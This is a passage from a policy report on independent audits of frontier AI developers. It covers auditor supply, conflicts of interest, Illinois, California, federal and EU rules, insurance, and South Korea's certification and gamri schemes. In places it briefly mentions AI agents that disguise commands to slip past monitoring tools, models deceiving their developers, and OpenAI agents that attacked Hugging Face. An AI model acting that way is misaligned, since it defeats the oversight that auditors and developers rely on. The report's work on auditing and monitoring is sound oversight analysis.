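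We can roughly estimate how many people frontier audits would need from METR's study of whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, which covered a single question and took about half a person-year of work. If a full audit covered ten questions of that size at each of six developers, it would take 30 people working full time for a year. At least 30 people almost certainly have suitable technical skills, but it is harder to find 30 who together cover all the necessary fields, have no ties to the companies and would accept an auditor's salary. The number would rise quickly if more companies needed audits or if the law required the continuous checks of AAL-3.

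### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

In September 2025, the UK government set out its plan to raise the quality of AI assurance. It considered certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms, and chose to start with individuals. Standards for assurance were still developing, and the government feared that certifying processes would suggest a consensus that did not exist. Accrediting firms had the same weakness, because accreditation bodies would have few standards to apply.

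Under the plan, a consortium of professional and standards bodies would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from their clients. A certificate or professional register could follow later, probably beginning with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards in computer security. The government also promised £11 million for new methods of assurance, with the first applications in spring 2026.

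A year later, the consortium, chaired by the computing institute BCS, was still working on the code, the skills framework and the guide to information, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). There was no agreed competence framework and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK, the trade association of Britain's technology industry, leads the consortium's industry group, so it has no obvious reason to understate progress. Meanwhile, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to make assurance results easier to compare.

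The order of work is sensible, since a register of qualified people means little until there is agreement on what they must know. But the plan is voluntary and meant for the whole AI market, and a general AI auditor's certificate would not by itself qualify anyone to inspect a frontier developer. The slow first year also suggests that Illinois cannot rely on a profession appearing by 2028 and will have to judge the first auditors by their staff and previous work.

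### Experts who come from the audited companies

People who have worked at a frontier developer often know best how it makes its models. In the checkpoint example, a former employee might know that the fine-tuning team keeps its own log, which nobody had mentioned to the auditor. But that person may also have friends on the team, own shares in the company, or have helped write the rule being audited. An auditor who excludes all such people loses knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere.

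Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, a required wait before someone moves from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. Waiting before joining an auditor lets loyalty to the developer fade, but it also lets technical knowledge go out of date. An engineer who left two years ago may never have used the company's current training software.

A narrower rule would make former employees wait only before auditing the company they left, so an engineer who left OpenAI could audit Google at once. But Google might fairly object to showing its secrets to someone who recently worked for a rival, especially if that person still owned the rival's shares. Another solution is to let former employees advise the audit team without drawing conclusions themselves. They could explain where records are and which questions to ask, and people without such ties would examine the answers.

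A waiting period before an auditor can join a developer she has audited also matters, because an auditor who hopes for a job there has a reason to please the developer. Suppose she earns $250,000 a year and could earn $750,000 at the developer. A one-year ban would cost her $500,000, unless another developer made a similar offer. If she had audited all six leading developers, the ban would cover most of the good jobs in her field. Some able people would then never become auditors. The auditing body could pay part of the lost salary during the wait, which would make audits more expensive but leave more people willing to do them.

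Universities and government institutes can supply people with weaker ties to the companies, though these people may need longer to learn how a developer works. The practical courses in the factory study suggest one way to shorten their training. Former employees could teach auditors using old or invented company records, without ever taking part in audits themselves.

### AI tools that need checking themselves

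Auditors already use AI because there is too much for people to read. METR's team at OpenAI, for instance, had AI agents do much of its analysis, though it thought they were often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can repeat them. They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for an auditor to see directly.

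An auditor needs to be able to recognise misconduct in a transcript. If the auditor uses an AI tool to review 1,000 transcripts, they also need to find out how often the tool misses misconduct. Tools can also use bad metrics. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct. The tool finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones. People can read the 125 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms, but the remaining 875 include 20 cases the tool missed. If the auditors read 100 of those 875 at random, they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one missed case. If they find one, they know the tool's list is incomplete and can read more transcripts.

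The auditors could also measure the tool's detection rate beforehand by adding 50 transcripts that they know contain misconduct. If the tool finds 40, its detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. A tool that finds obvious cheating may miss an agent that disguises its commands, so the auditors should plant disguised cases too.

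An auditor who uses Claude to examine Anthropic relies on the audited company's own product, and Claude may share the weaknesses of the models whose transcripts it reads. Using a competitor's model could mean sending Anthropic's secrets to that competitor's servers. The auditor could avoid both problems by running an independently developed model on its own computers, if one is capable enough for the work.

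Summaries of secret material are the hardest to check, because the auditor cannot compare them with the originals. One team member could have permission to read a random sample of the originals under strict supervision and report only whether the summaries were accurate. That person would need to be able to interpret the material as well as the tool that summarized it, so an audit that uses automation needs fewer experts but still needs some.

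## Audit laws and proposals in the United States and Europe

Illinois is the only US state that has ordered frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the first audits are not due until 2028. California has written rules for auditors but does not require any developer to use one. Congress has only proposals so far. In Europe, the AI Act requires checks on how companies build certain AI systems but lets most companies do the checks themselves.

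### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

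The audit is compulsory for a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers with less revenue that train such models need no audit, but they must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would be over the limit.

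Either threshold can exempt a developer of dangerous models from the audit. Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products, could train a very capable model and still earn less than $500 million. Training methods are also improving, so a future model as capable as today's best might need fewer than 10^26 operations.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the company decides what that approach is.

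In the checkpoint example, an auditor in Illinois would probably have to report the untested release as a material deviation, but would not have to say whether the danger threshold was sensible. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could expose the faulty release software. The mandatory audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different part of the Act.

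The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the Act does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services, or give any public body a role in choosing the auditor. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier safety.

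Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly entitle auditors to interview staff, so they may struggle to learn about anything that was not documented.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, and the Act does not expressly entitle them to the full text.

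A bad audit report does not stop a release. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to get an audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The cheapest AAL-2 audit would also cost about $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than a developer that commissioned a thorough one.

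### A California bill to place evaluators inside companies

AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would go much further. It would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to the summary *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Legislators may still change or reject the bill.

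AB 1 defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, regardless of its revenue. Frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. California's emergency services office could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An auditor's findings in Illinois do not expose developers to comparable orders.

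State assignment would remove the developer's power to reward a lenient evaluator with another contract, as it did in Gujarat. Evaluators working on site could also learn of a late change to a model before launch rather than months later. But they might grow too friendly with the staff. US bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reported to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its examiners had become too deferential. The bill's official summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators, how long they would stay at one company or what they could publish.

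Bauer-Kahan's office also wants to close a gap in incident reporting. It is unclear whether existing California law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Illinois law has a similar gap, because a loss of control is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer is reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a hacking exercise. AB 1 would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

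Another new California bill, SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. METR had planned a similar check at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but the company dropped it midway, which SB 27 would prohibit.

### California's registered auditors and voluntary verifiers

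California had considered compulsory audits several times before. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits of developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An early version of SB 53, now the state's main law on frontier developers, would have required yearly audits of whether each developer followed its own safety protocol, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law in 2025.

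The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists other attempts to require audits. Legislators dropped audit requirements from SB 503, on AI in health care, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. An early version of AB 1064, on chatbots for children, also required audits. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025.

The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they should apply, and how to keep them independent and competent. Business groups had made the same complaint, calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". California therefore decided to organise the auditors first, whereas Illinois set a date for audits and left the market to supply them. The outcome matters beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues the same about the state's choices in implementing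 SB 53, which most of the Illinois law already resembles.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Under SB 813, the state approves independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems and models. SB 813 does not require developers to hire anyone, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors, so the phrase "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is misleading.

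Auditors' duty of confidentiality will need careful limits. A 2025 version of AB 1405 let auditors disclose a client's information to obey a subpoena, defend themselves in a case brought by the client, or answer a regulator's official inquiry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The exception for inquiries does not help an auditor who finds a serious danger before a regulator asks about it.

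The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. IVOs would have applied the safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field in which companies use AI. Legislators removed the commission and the state standards on 24 August, according to the software trade group BSA. BSA welcomed the change but still considered a California scheme for IVOs premature.

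The version Newsom signed, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, and consult working groups on safety standards. It must certify the first IVOs by 1 January 2028. Developers do not need an IVO's approval to release a model, so a negative assessment has no automatic legal effect.

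State approval does not ensure that an IVO is financially independent of developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. METR also used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. An IVO that cannot pay for this much computing will depend on the developer to provide it, even if the IVO charges the developer no fee.

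Other states have begun more cautiously. Connecticut chose a pilot scheme in 2026. Virginia told a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

### Competing verifiers and the dispute over liability

The theory behind IVOs is that private verifiers can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. Gillian Hadfield, one of the academics campaigning for IVOs, developed this theory with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, under the name "regulatory markets". In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a mass-casualty attack. It then licenses private verifiers, which work out how to check for that outcome. Every developer must hire a verifier, but can choose which one. Verifiers compete by finding cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence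 of any that approves unsafe developers.

Competition could lead verifiers to develop better methods. For example, one might find a way to search training logs automatically and do in a week what takes its rivals a month. A government agency would have less reason to develop such a method and might not be able to pay the people who could.

But a developer may prefer a lenient verifier to a skilful one. Under the theory, the government is supposed to prevent this by rechecking verifiers' work and revoking licences, for which it needs its own experts. The government can revoke a licence much more easily when a verifier misses a forged log than when a verifier underestimates a risk of catastrophe, because the catastrophe may not happen for years, if at all.

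California has adopted only part of the theory. The state will approve verifiers and can remove them, but it has dropped its plan to set safety standards. It also does not require developers to hire a verifier, so verifiers will have to persuade them to do so.

One way to create demand for audits is to protect approved developers from lawsuits. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion in damages, an expected cost of $20 million a year. If an IVO's approval blocked such claims, the developer would willingly pay $1 million for it, and the state would not need to require audits.

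The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let a developer use its certificate as a defence against some claims for injury or damage. By July 2026, the committee's account of the bill no longer included this defence, only a provision that failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself make a company liable.

The case for a shield is that courts are slow, juries may not understand model testing, and a developer that has passed a demanding check deserves some certainty. Without it, careful developers might hold back useful products. The case against is that the shield removes $20 million a year of the developer's incentive to prevent the accident and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to developers, because even a poor audit would block the claims.

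A weaker protection seems better. Courts could treat a verifier's approval as evidence that a developer took reasonable care, and let an injured person rebut it by showing that the developer hid records or that the verifier never looked at the relevant danger. Developers would still get some legal protection from an honest audit, but less from a careless one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different bill from the one Pritzker signed, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would not require an audit. This is worse for the public than the original SB 813, because nobody independent would have to check whether the published documents were true.

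### Proposals in Congress and early access for the government

The proposed FRONTIER Act would bring IVOs into federal law. Freedman and Hadfield explain that licensed IVOs would evaluate whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Auditors in Illinois do not have to assess this. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, so the campaigns for the two bills are closely connected.

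Judging whether a framework is good enough is more useful than checking whether staff followed it, but much harder. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, so an independent verification organization (IVO) could follow its procedure perfectly and still be wrong about the risk.

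The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year to check their compliance with the law and judge whether their safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate.

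The draft would give IVOs access to staff and to unredacted documents and records. The Center would receive the IVOs' results, publish combined findings and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke an IVO's licence. Federal officials would therefore see more than officials in Illinois will, but customers may not be able to tell from the combined findings which developer did badly.

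For three years after enactment, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate model development. If Congress passed it in 2027, it could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The Illinois law lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits that are at least as strict. As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft in Congress.

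Anthropic has moved from experimenting with outside tests in 2024 to supporting compulsory ones. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports with few restrictions. It has a commercial interest in rules that it already largely meets, but publishing reviews this way would take away the control over publication that it has long kept.

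A June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, nevertheless argues that the scheme works like a licence. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, so developers have good reason to cooperate.

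Unlike private auditors, government testers do not need the developer's fees, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons. But they test a finished model, so their work cannot replace an audit of the development process. Officials might also delay the model of a company they dislike, or rush one that the armed forces want. If they keep the test results secret, outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

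Federal policy has changed direction before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models in 2023, while the federal government has more recently opposed state attempts to regulate them. The work of an auditor hired under Illinois law does not depend on the White House's current position, though Congress could override that law.

### Europe: conformity assessment and the code of practice

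The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

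The assessment covers the development process as well as the product. The provider examines its quality management system and technical documentation, and checks that it designed and developed the system as documented. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider does all this itself, which is known in standards language as a first-party check. A European label on hiring software therefore does not mean that anyone outside the company has examined it.

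Providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved for the work. AI in medical devices and other regulated products needs an outside check if existing product law requires one.

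A notified body audits the quality management system and reviews the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data and, if it cannot otherwise determine whether the system complies, the model itself. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. A bad result has greater consequences than in Illinois, because the provider cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU without the notified body's certificate, which can later be suspended or withdrawn. The public can generally learn that a certificate exists but has no right to read the full assessment.

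The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues still gave the original date in July.

The rules for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers, have applied since 2 August 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

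Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire an outside auditor every year, but the AI Act does not require this of these developers. A developer that expects an evaluation has some reason to keep good records, but the Commission decides when to conduct one.

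A code of practice published in July 2025 comes closer to requiring outside checks. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. The Commission's AI Office receives the reports, while the public gets at most a summary.

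The European code's outside evaluators examine the model and need not check whether staff followed the company's safety framework. Under the code, each developer assesses that itself at least once a year, while the Illinois law will require an outside auditor to do so. If a company followed both sets of rules, outsiders would examine both its model and its procedures, but nobody would be responsible for combining the results.

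### Insurance as a private route

Insurers could require similar checks without a new law. A developer that wanted insurance would let the insurer's auditor inspect its tests and security, and a poor report would mean a higher premium or no policy. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has both inspected and insured its customers' boilers since 1866. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults mattered, but frontier AI has caused far fewer disasters for them to study.

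Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment, and that licensed verifiers would make insurance against these risks possible. This also means that demand from insurers may not be enough to get audits started, since insurers would need the audits before they could price coverage.

Suppose an insurer offers a developer $100 million of coverage and estimates a 3% chance each year of having to pay all of it, for an expected annual cost of $3 million. If an audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 2%, the expected cost falls by $1 million, so the developer could recover the price of a $600,000 audit through a lower premium. But because the insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, it would still have little reason to investigate the risk of much larger disasters.

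A law could raise the minimum cover, though insurers might refuse to sell enough of it. Insurance also works only if developers can be held liable. If an IVO's approval blocked lawsuits, a developer would need less insurance, and its insurer would have less reason to send an auditor.

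## The Korean scheme and its place among assurance proposals

South Korea does not require an independent auditor to check how companies develop AI. Its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, encourages voluntary certification. An older law requires outside supervision of large public IT projects while contractors are building them, a practice called gamri. In 2024, a white paper proposed independent supervisors for AI too, modeled on those in the construction industry. The proposal has no legal force, but it comes closer to an audit of the development process than anything in the AI Basic Act.

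### Article 30: support for certification

Article 30 is mainly about state help. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) gives its official English title as "Support for verification and certification of safety and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence". The Minister of Science and ICT may support checks that private organisations carry out voluntarily. The ministry can publish guidelines for developers, fund research, help build test equipment and train specialists. It can also give small firms information and money to help them get certified.

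Two further paragraphs concern high-impact AI, the Act's category for systems with serious effects on people. Companies that develop, use or provide such a system must try to get it verified or certified beforehand. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to certified products.

Suppose a company builds software that scores loan applicants. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists loan assessment as a high-impact use, along with hiring, medical devices and the supply of drinking water. The company must therefore try to get a certificate before it sells the software. It can try and fail, or perhaps ask for a quotation and decide the price is too high, and the Act sets no fine for either.

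The preference in public purchasing may influence companies more. In a hypothetical case where certification costs 20 million won and a public contract would bring 200 million won of profit, certification pays for itself if it raises the company's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. A company that sells only to private banks would gain nothing from the preference.

Public buyers also need to distinguish certification from a newer label. Since 21 July 2026, Article 16 has directed public bodies to give priority to AI products in general. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, explains that a product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI. *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (이, 2026) reports that the software company 42Maru obtained this status in September for a language model and a document-search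 product. The confirmation shows that the products use AI, but not whether they are safe or how 42Maru developed them.

이 (2026), in *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야"*, reports a warning that public contracts for AI should specify who is responsible for updates, performance and security incidents, because data and models keep changing after delivery. A public buyer could use the same contract to require development records, whether or not the product has a certificate.

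### What companies must do themselves

The Act's binding duties are in other articles, and companies carry them out without an outside auditor. Article 32 applies to what the law firm Cooley (2026) calls "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit their findings to the ministry.

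Article 32 therefore covers part of the development process, but the ministry receives the company's own account of its work, and no independent party has to compare that account with the training logs.

Article 34 applies to high-impact AI regardless of how much computing power went into it. The provider of the loan software must carry out a risk management plan, arrange human oversight and protect users. It must also have a plan for explaining the software's results as far as technically possible, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data. It must keep records of these measures, which the draft decree required for five years. An auditor could use these records, but the Act does not require the company to hire one.

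Under the draft decree, as Chambers describes it, a provider must post some of this information on its website: the main points of its risk management plan and its methods of explanation, its user protection measures, and the contact details of the person in charge. A rejected applicant would then know whom to ask, but could not check whether the company followed its plan.

Article 35 asks providers to try to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights. They may do this themselves or hire a third party, and public buyers are to prefer products that have been assessed. A company can therefore gain the same advantage from an assessment by its own staff as from an independent one.

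The two sets of duties can overlap. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system may be both high-performance and high-impact. If a bank used a very large language model to assess loans, for example, Article 32 would apply because of the model's computing power and Article 34 because of its use. The model's developer and the bank's software supplier would then need to agree on who holds which records.

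Companies must decide whether their AI is high-impact, though they can ask the ministry to confirm it. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with extensions for complex cases. ITIF noted that neither the Act nor the draft specified how often a company must repeat the review or whether a major update triggers a new one. This gap matters for the loan software, which might sort paperwork at first and later recommend which applicants to reject.

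Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure how to apply it. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September. The largest reported group, 212 enquiries, concerned transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. Companies also remained unsure how high-impact AI was defined.

### When the ministry can investigate

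Article 40 lets the ministry investigate suspected breaches of the labelling rules and of Articles 32 and 34. Officials can demand data, visit the company and examine its business records. If they confirm a breach, they can order the company to stop and correct it.

The Korean scheme gives outsiders compulsory access to records of how a company developed its AI. But the ministry must suspect the company first, and it may never suspect a badly run company that produces tidy reports. Regular audits would also cover companies that nobody suspects.

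The fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $21,000), and they apply to only three failures: not telling users about the AI, not appointing a required representative in Korea, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that skipped its Article 32 risk assessment would be fined only if the ministry discovered the omission and ordered it to do the assessment, and the company refused. The lowest cost estimate for an AAL-1 audit is about 14 times the maximum fine.

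A corrective order could cost a company far more than the fine if it stopped a profitable service. But companies have little to fear for now, because the Act has a one-year grace period after taking effect (Chung, 2026, *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*).

The law is stricter with people who leak secrets. According to ITIF, anyone who discloses business secrets learned while carrying out duties under the Act can be fined up to 30 million won or imprisoned for up to three years. This penalty addresses one of the main objections to outside access. But it may not cover a private certifier working under an ordinary contract, so a Korean audit law would probably need to extend it.

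### How the CAT certificate works

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which writes technical standards and tests products, runs Korea's best-known AI certification, the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). Companies and public bodies apply for it voluntarily. The government of Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, received a certificate in May 2026.

The applicant first decides what to submit for CAT certification. This can be an AI product, but Gyeonggi Province submitted its arrangements for governing AI and received what DigitalToday reports was the first Korean certificate in that category. The province introduces AI into its administration and public services, so TTA was examining an organisation that uses AI, whether or not it also trains models.

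The next step is to set the criteria. For Gyeonggi, TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations should govern their adoption and use of AI. For products, TTA uses requirements for trustworthy AI that draw on its own guidebook for developers. TTA therefore helps write some of the rules it applies. This keeps the rules and the assessment consistent, but TTA's assessors may be slow to notice weaknesses in rules their colleagues wrote.

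TTA then gathered evidence in five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance with regulations, and risk management. In Gyeonggi, the governor has final responsibility, a committee reviews and advises, an AI bureau coordinates, and individual departments apply the systems. To test whether this structure works in practice, an assessor could choose one chatbot and ask to see the committee's advice, the bureau's response and the department's decision to go ahead. If the department had launched the chatbot before asking the committee, the organisation chart would not reflect how the decision was made.

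Finally, TTA decided to grant the certificate. DigitalToday's report mentions no expiry date. The period of validity matters because a new governor could reorganise the AI bureau, and a product can change much faster than a bureau. A buyer should check which version or department TTA examined, when, and what changes would require a new assessment.

The Gyeonggi certificate does not show how a supplier trained the models the province uses. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the Korean Standards Association gave KT DS, an IT company, in October 2026 has similar limits. It covers the company's management of AI development, operation and risk (주, 2026, *표준협회, KT DS에 AI경영시스템 국제표준 ISO/IEC 42001 인증 수여*).

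Another TTA service comes closer to the development process. *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026) reports that in August 2026 TTA began certifying AI for manufacturing, from data preparation through development to operation. An assessor who follows one product through all these stages can notice when one team's records contradict another's. For example, the data team may have recorded only summer temperatures at a factory, while the engineers claim the product works all year.

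### One item from the developers' guidebook

TTA's guidebook for developers of trustworthy AI contains 15 requirements, divided into 67 verification items. The requirements cover a system's life cycle, from planning and design through data, model development and implementation to operation. At the planning stage, for instance, developers should manage risks, assign responsibilities and plan their tests. They should then describe their data, look for abnormal records and reduce bias. During model development, they should check open-source software, prepare for attacks and find ways to explain results. Later requirements include a safe mode for when something goes wrong and a clear account of what the service can do.

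The guidebook also asks developers to keep a history of changes, including those to training data. Suppose the loan company began with 200,000 past applications. In February, its staff removed 12,000 duplicates and added 30,000 applications from a region where the bank had just opened branches. The second version should contain 218,000 records.

An assessor could first ask for the change log, which should show who made the changes, when and why. The assessor would then count the records in the file the engineers used for training. If there were 230,000, the engineers had added the new applications but had not removed the duplicates, so the model was trained without a correction described in the log.

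The assessor would also ask whether anyone had retested the model. If the only test report was from January, it would cover a model trained on the first version of the data. The company might have good results for its old customers and no results for those in the new region. Rejected applicants could not discover this, and even a test of the finished software would not show that the company had skipped the retest.

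In this example, a developer could truthfully answer the same item by stating that it has a system for tracking data versions. The guidebook gives an auditor useful questions, but the value of the answers depends on whether anyone checks them against the files.

The number of items passed is also a poor measure of safety. A company might pass 66 of the 67 items, but the one it failed might concern attacks that let strangers read customers' data. Because the guidebook was written for AI in general, an auditor of a frontier developer would also need criteria for dangerous capabilities, the theft of model weights and the internal use of unreleased models.

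### Gamri for public IT projects

Korea's Electronic Government Act defines gamri as an audit in which someone independent of both the client and the contractor comprehensively checks the construction or operation of an information system and gets problems corrected.

Gamri is generally compulsory when a public IT project costs at least 500 million won (about $350,000), not counting simple purchases of hardware and software. It can also be compulsory for cheaper systems that serve the public directly or that several agencies share. An AI system for handling benefit claims would need gamri under the same conditions as any other system.

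Only registered firms may do this work. To register, a firm needs enough capital and a minimum number of full-time auditors, at least one of them senior. Senior auditors must hold a high-level engineering qualification in computing or pass a special examination for information systems auditors. Other auditors can qualify with a lower technical licence and several years of experience.

On large projects, the auditors typically examine the requirements, then the design, and finally the nearly finished system. They report faults at each stage and later check whether the contractor has corrected them. If the requirements for a benefits system omit an appeals process, the auditors can report this before anyone writes the software, when correcting it costs much less than it would after launch.

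Incentives are better than in most AI audits because the public agency hires the auditor, rather than the contractor being audited. The agency wants a system that works, so it has some reason to value a critical auditor. It may still prefer a favorable audit if a delay would embarrass its managers.

Gamri covers the project the agency has ordered. If the contractor builds the benefits system on a model from OpenAI or Google, the gamri auditor can examine how the contractor adapted and tested the model, but has no right to inspect the developer's training records in California.

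### A proposal to supervise AI like construction

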